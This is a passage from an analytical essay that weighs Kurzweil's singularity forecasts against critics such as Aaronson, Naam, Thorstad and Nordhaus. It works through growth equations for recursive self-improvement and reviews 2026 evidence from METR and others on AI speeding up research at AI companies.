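where T is the temperature, k_B is Boltzmann's constant and κ is the stiffness of whatever holds the part in place. At body temperature, a part held with a stiffness of 0.1 newtons per metre moves by about 0.2 billionths of a metre, roughly the width of an atom. A mounting a hundred times stiffer reduces this tenfold, which is why designers wanted to use diamond. But nobody knew how to make such parts, or how to keep them clean in a bloodstream full of sticky proteins.

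Kurzweil had answered similar objections in *The Singularity Is Near*. The chemist Richard Smalley had said a robot's fingers would be too fat and too sticky to place individual atoms. Kurzweil replied that living cells already contain molecular machines, such as the ribosome, which builds proteins one piece at a time. He also cited an experiment in which tiny capsules of insulin-producing cells had treated diabetes in rats. The capsules' pores were small enough to keep antibodies out.

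The ribosome proves that molecular machines can work in the body, but it is soft and wet, and it uses the shaking and stickiness that would ruin a gearbox. Jones thought nanotechnology would have to learn from such machines, so the example supports him at least as much as Kurzweil. The capsules were containers and could not steer, compute or communicate.

Since then, researchers have built some of the pieces. In 2025 a team led by Deblina Sarkar at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology attached microscopic electronic devices to immune cells and injected them into mice. The cells carried the devices through the bloodstream to an inflamed part of the brain, where the devices stimulated nearby neurons when exposed to infrared light. This is close to what Kurzweil described, since it required no brain surgery. But the devices went only where there was inflammation and could not send information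 back out.

Today's brain interfaces still require surgery. The implant that Neuralink first placed in a person in January 2024 has 1,024 electrodes, while the neocortex has about 16 billion neurons. If each electrode connected to one neuron, reaching one neuron in a thousand by 2039 would take 14 doublings in 15 years. Stevenson and Kording found that the number of neurons researchers could record at once had been doubling about every seven years. Kurzweil's prediction does not require a connection to every neuron, and a new method could beat the old trend, but nobody has shown how many connections would make a person more intelligent.

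None of this amounts to the merger Kurzweil predicts. In *Sorry, Sam and Elon, we have not reached the Singularity*, Marcus applies the definition Kurzweil gave in a *Time* interview and writes, "We are clearly not there yet".

### Aaronson's reasons for thinking it is far off

The computer scientist Scott Aaronson reviewed the same book in *The Singularity Is Far* (2008). He shared Kurzweil's wish to overcome disease and death, and thought people would have to grant rights to machines that asked for them with enough wit. He also accepted that known physics allows brain uploading, but doubted that it would happen before 2045, "or even 2300".

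Aaronson's main reason came from his own field, where people can often state a problem perfectly and still have no idea how to solve it. He had learned to look for easier questions that researchers would have to answer first, and he thought the Singularity had many. Researchers pursuing a distant goal may also discover on the way that it was the wrong one. He could not say what might make uploading look foolish, but he thought the lack of a known objection meant less the further off the goal was.

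Aaronson said that, if forced to guess, he would expect human-level AI to take "a slog of many more centuries or millennia", though he allowed for surprises. In the comments, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky accused him of treating his ignorance of how to build AI as evidence that it was far away. Yudkowsky said that flight and atomic energy had looked fifty years off, or impossible, even when they were five years off. AI has since improved far faster than Aaronson's guess implied, and in 2022 he took leave from his university to work on AI safety at OpenAI. His warning about uploading has held up better, as nobody has yet emulated even a worm.

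Aaronson also questioned Vinge's belief that future minds would be beyond human understanding. Any general-purpose computer can simulate any other, given enough time and memory, so he suggested that people could in principle follow a superintelligence by watching it in extreme slow motion. Gwern Branwen gives a good answer to this kind of argument in *Complexity no Bar to AI*. An ant with billions of years and galaxies of notebooks might be able to work through human civilisation, but no such ant exists, and the understanding would be in the notebooks rather than in the ant.

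### Naam's sums

Ramez Naam, a science-fiction writer who taught at Kurzweil's Singularity University, argued in a post for the novelist Charlie Stross's blog that AI improving AI was unlikely to cause an intelligence explosion. He thought each improvement would make the next one harder. He accepted that people could build smarter-than-human machines, and Gizmodo's *Is it time to give up on the Singularity?* quotes him saying he believed this "100%".

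Naam's example was chemistry, where the work needed to simulate a molecule rises much faster than the molecule's size. Even the fastest approximate methods take four times as long when the size doubles. Suppose designing a mind is similar, so that a mind of intelligence I takes work proportional to I², and a designer can do work proportional to its own intelligence. If the human team has intelligence 1 and its AI has intelligence 2, the AI can do two units of work, which is enough to design a mind of intelligence √2, or 1.41. That successor would be only 71% as intelligent as the AI, and intelligence would continue to fall with each generation.

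The original post gave this result, rounded to 70%, but the calculation is flawed. On the same scale, the human team could only have built an AI as intelligent as itself, so the AI of intelligence 2 would never have existed.

Naam, in *The Singularity is Further Than it Appears*, an updated version of the post, gives different numbers. They follow if one unit of human effort is enough to build a mind of intelligence 2, which takes four units of work. Each designer can then do four times its own intelligence in work, and

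Iₙ₊₁ = √(4Iₙ) = 2√Iₙ

The successive AIs have intelligence 2, 2.83, 3.36 and 3.67, with gains of 41%, 19% and 9%. They approach 4 without ever reaching it. Naam says this would double the first AI's intelligence overall, which he calls "Not a takeoff".

Gwern points out that an AI could always copy itself, so its successor need not be less intelligent. This defeats the 70% version but not the revised one. He also objects that Naam assumes each generation gets the same amount of computing, whereas a successful AI could obtain more. This objection applies to both versions. If every generation had ten times as much computing, the formula would become Iₙ₊₁ = √(40Iₙ), and the ceiling would rise from 4 to 40.

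The formula also has each designer start from scratch. If a designer could keep its predecessor's work and do only the additional work, the ceiling would disappear. A small increase dI takes 2I dI of work, and the designer works at a rate proportional to I, so I cancels out and intelligence rises indefinitely, but at a constant rate rather than explosively.

Gwern also replies that improvement can matter even if it eventually stops. A human brain has 113 times as many neurons as a cat's, and although each extra neuron presumably added less than the one before, people still have far more power over the world than cats do. Small advantages also accumulate. He calculates that the best chess program of 2016 would score about 94% in single games against Magnus Carlsen at his peak, and would win about 99.8% of five-game matches. Science and business are less clear-cut than chess, but a rival who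 is slightly better at every decision can still end up far ahead.

Naam also gave the real example of Intel, which uses thousands of engineers and huge numbers of processors to design better processors, which then help design the next ones. This loop helped produce Moore's law, but the doubling time stayed roughly constant. The comparison leaves out an important difference. Faster chips did not make Intel's engineers more intelligent or numerous, whereas in an intelligence explosion the machines being designed would do the engineers' jobs.

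### When feedback runs away

Researchers usually express the general condition with one equation. Let A be the capability of AI systems, however measured, and let

dA/dt = kAʳ

where k sets the speed and r says how strongly capability feeds back into its own growth.

| Value of r | How capability grows |
|---|---|
| 0 | By the same amount each year |
| Between 0 and 1 | Faster than that, but slower than an exponential |
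| 1 | Exponentially |
| Above 1 | Towards infinity at a definite date |

With r = 2 and a starting level of 1, for example, the solution is A = 1/(1 − kt), which becomes infinite when t reaches 1/k. Naam's square law, revised so that each designer builds on earlier work, has r = 0. If the difficulty rises as Iᵖ instead of I², then r is 2 − p, so there is a runaway only if p is below 1.

The complexity brake fits into the same equation. When people do the research, growth in a technology depends on the number of researchers and on β, the strength of the brake. If AI does the research instead, and better AI amounts to more researchers, then r = 2 − β, and growth runs away only if β is below 1. The figures from "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" give a β of 0.2 for computer chips and about 3 for the American economy, so r would be 1.8 for chips and −1 for the economy. Although both have a brake,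 growth would run away in the first case and slow down in the second.

*The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* explains that software progress keeps accelerating if doubling the research effort more than doubles how efficiently the software uses computing. In 2024 Ege Erdil and colleagues at Epoch AI estimated this for several kinds of software. Most were above the threshold and the chess program Stockfish was below it, but the uncertainties were wide. *The AI explosion might never happen* describes the two outcomes that the researcher Tom Davidson expects from this feedback loop. In a "software singularity", each doubling of software efficiency comes sooner than the last, and in a "software fizzle", each comes later. Even a singularity would eventually become a fizzle as the remaining improvements ran out.

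*The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), published by the research organisation Forethought, adds a condition that these models leave out. Capability can reach infinity by a definite date only if the time needed to design, train and deploy each new system shrinks towards zero. In a model that Ray Solomonoff proposed in 1985, AIs doing research repeatedly double the speed of the computers they run on. If the first doubling takes two years, the next takes one year and the one after that six months, so infinitely many doublings fit into four years. But if each doubling takes at least a month, at most 48 fit into four years.

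The paper shows that growth can then still be faster than exponential, though never infinite. That conflicts with a literal mathematical singularity, which Kurzweil never expected. His millionfold expansion between 2029 and 2045 needs only 20 doublings, one every almost ten months, which ordinary exponential growth could deliver. Epoch estimates that the computing needed for a given level of AI performance halves every eight months. If that continued, the computing needed would fall by a factor of 17 million over the same period. But a program that needs a millionth of the computing is not a million times more intelligent, and nobody has said how to measure a millionfold increase in intelligence.

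### Thorstad's burden of proof

The philosopher David Thorstad thinks that people who predict an intelligence explosion have not come close to justifying the growth it requires. In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, he takes them to claim that AI's intelligence will grow at an accelerating rate until it is orders of magnitude greater than people's. Even if intelligence doubled every two years, a thousandfold increase would take twenty years. In a model by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, the same increase takes less than 18 months, and intelligence becomes infinite a few days later.

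Thorstad argues that such an unusual claim needs very strong evidence, and that showing that it is possible is not enough. Like Allen and Greaves, he expects progress to get harder, and he cites the falling productivity of research on drugs and computer chips. He adds that decades of exponential hardware growth did not increase machine intelligence by nearly the same factor.

Rapid growth also often stops. In 1960 Heinz von Foerster and colleagues fitted a curve to world population and projected that the population would become infinite on 13 November 2026. Growth has since slowed, and the population is now a little over eight billion.

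Thorstad is right that most fields have diminishing returns, but the threshold above shows that this cannot settle the question. Computer chips, one of his own examples, had strongly diminishing returns, yet they would still meet the threshold if better chips supplied the researchers who improve them. The population curve also offers some evidence for both sides. It fitted a very long period of history, probably because more people had more ideas and better ideas could feed more people. It failed when families chose to have fewer children, whereas AI companies will probably keep wanting to run more copies of a useful program.

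Thorstad also asks his opponents to prove more than they may need to. He interprets the philosopher David Chalmers as describing a machine as far beyond the best human mind as that mind is beyond a mouse's. A machine that did ten years of good research every year would fall well short of that but would still change the world. He does treat weaker claims about economic growth separately, and says they deserve serious consideration.

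### Economic tests

The economist William Nordhaus looked for early signs of a singularity in economic statistics. In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?*, first released in 2015, he argued that a singularity depends on whether information can replace other things. If it can, computers and software will make up a growing share of the economy, and their rapid improvement will raise growth in the rest of the economy. If it cannot, people will spend a smaller share of their money on computing as it gets cheaper, and growth will depend on whatever remains scarce.

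For instance, suppose computing makes up 5% of the economy and improves by 30% a year. That adds about 1.5 percentage points to growth. If its share then falls to 1%, the same improvement adds only 0.3 points.

Nordhaus concluded that the singularity was not near. He checked for several changes that should come before one, including faster productivity growth and a rising share of income for owners of capital, and most of the tests came out negative. Some trends did go in the right direction, such as the growing share of computers and software in companies' capital, but so slowly that he thought a singularity would take about a century.

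John Quiggin also considered the demand for computing in his 2005 review of Kurzweil's book. He argued that making computing a thousand times better adds much less than a thousand times the value if people already use it for the most valuable tasks. AI has since created a large new demand for computing, but its effect on the rest of the economy has been modest so far. The economist Noah Smith notes in Noahpinion's *What will more intelligence actually do for us?* that AI now solves problems that had defeated mathematicians for decades, while employment has changed little and productivity growth is good but unremarkable.

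If an intelligence explosion began inside a few AI companies, economic statistics would probably be among the last places it showed up. Nordhaus's tests are therefore better suited to checking Kurzweil's prediction that all of human life will have changed by 2045 than to checking whether AI research is speeding up.

### Evidence from inside the AI companies

By 2026, AI companies were publishing figures on how much of their own work AI did. Anthropic said that its AI model, Claude, wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged in May and "led" 26% of its AI research and development in August. OpenAI said in September that it had built an "automated research intern" that could do well-defined tasks that take a skilled researcher a few days. People at both companies still chose what to work on.

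In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, a guest post on Smith's blog that September, Naam used the same companies' data to argue that a runaway was not close. He pointed out that OpenAI's models completed, without help, only 86% of research tasks that would take a person under 15 minutes. Their success rate was 80% on tasks of about 15 minutes, whereas on a typical benchmark a recent OpenAI model would reach that rate on tasks of about four hours, 16 times as long. Anthropic's chart showed no research tasks that Claude completed entirely on its own. Naam estimated that the feedback would have to be five to ten times stronger to sustain itself, though he added that forecasters had often underestimated AI and that he might be doing the same.

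Much stronger evidence on the other side came two months later, on 5 November, when METR published a report based on 11 weeks of examining Anthropic's internal data. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that Anthropic's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR was confident that faster growth in the computing power used for training was not the cause. It guessed that AI itself accounted for about 80% of the acceleration, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026).

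On those figures, Anthropic's progress would have sped up to about 1.2 times its old rate without AI, and AI raised that to 1.9 times. Its own models therefore made its progress about 1.6 times as fast as it would otherwise have been. The measure was Anthropic's version of an index on which, by Epoch's rule of thumb, five points correspond to a doubling of the length of task a model can do. A steady rise on that index already means exponential growth in task length, so the speed-up made growth faster than exponential, at least for that year.

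The index covers tasks that are easy to check, and METR warned that it might exaggerate the real improvement. METR also thought growth between 2023 and 2025 might have been unusually slow, which would make the recent change look larger. Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR considered most useful. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reprints a post in which Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said that publishing the details could help other companies go faster. He accepted that withholding them made METR's work harder to check.

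METR takes no payment for its evaluations, although AI companies give it free use of their models, as Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* explains. METR (2026) had already criticised Anthropic in May, concluding that the company had not adequately supported an earlier assessment of the risks from automated AI research, partly because the assessment relied on a weak staff survey. For the November report, employees estimated in informal polls that the best internal model made them about 12 times as productive. METR gave this estimate little weight because people guess such numbers quickly and a company can speed up much less than its individual workers do. In a separate survey that METR (2026) published in May, respondents thought AI tools had made their work 1.4 to 2 times as valuable and three times as fast.

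A burst of progress can also have other causes. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* found that on three of four measures, models trained to reason step by step improved two to three times as fast as earlier kinds. The speedup came largely from new training methods and letting models compute for longer before answering. *Over eight months of progress in two* quotes Anthropic crediting people, not AI, for the advances it could identify behind one of its biggest jumps in 2026. If the recent acceleration came mostly from a few such discoveries, it could fade once researchers have fully exploited them.

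Naam and METR contradict each other less than they seem to. An assistant that fails at many tasks can still save researchers a lot of time, and METR also found that people remained in charge of the work. They disagree more about what comes next. METR saw no major bottleneck that would stop further progress in the following 12 months, but had little confidence in that conclusion. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz was more alarmed, writing in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that a simple extrapolation puts full self-improvement less than a year away. "RSI" stands for recursive self-improvement, the loop in which AI builds its own successors.

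In Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?*, Smith describes two other attempts to predict the next step. The economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas found that AI progress had sped up but that each unit of progress cost more than the last, and concluded that ideas in the field were probably getting harder to find. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel compares AI research to mathematics, where answers are easy to check and models went from failing at simple sums to solving famous problems in about three years. He expects an automated researcher to do about 50 times as much in a week as a person. But checking an idea in AI often requires training a model, so even a faster researcher has to wait for the result and pay for the computing.

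Parker Whitfill and Tom Cunningham discussed a new economic model of the same feedback in a July note for METR. Such models depend on how much experiments limit AI research and how quickly ideas run out when AI does most of the searching. One year of acceleration at one company, with the best evidence redacted, is not enough to determine either quantity precisely.

If AI research does start to accelerate itself, Kurzweil could reasonably hope that the resulting machines would also solve the engineering problems of nanobots. The devices would still have to be tested in animals and then in people. Suppose an AI produced a good design in 2032 and the trials took about ten years, as they usually do for a drug. The first approved nanobots would then arrive in 2042, but Kurzweil expects people to be connecting their brains to the cloud in the 2030s.
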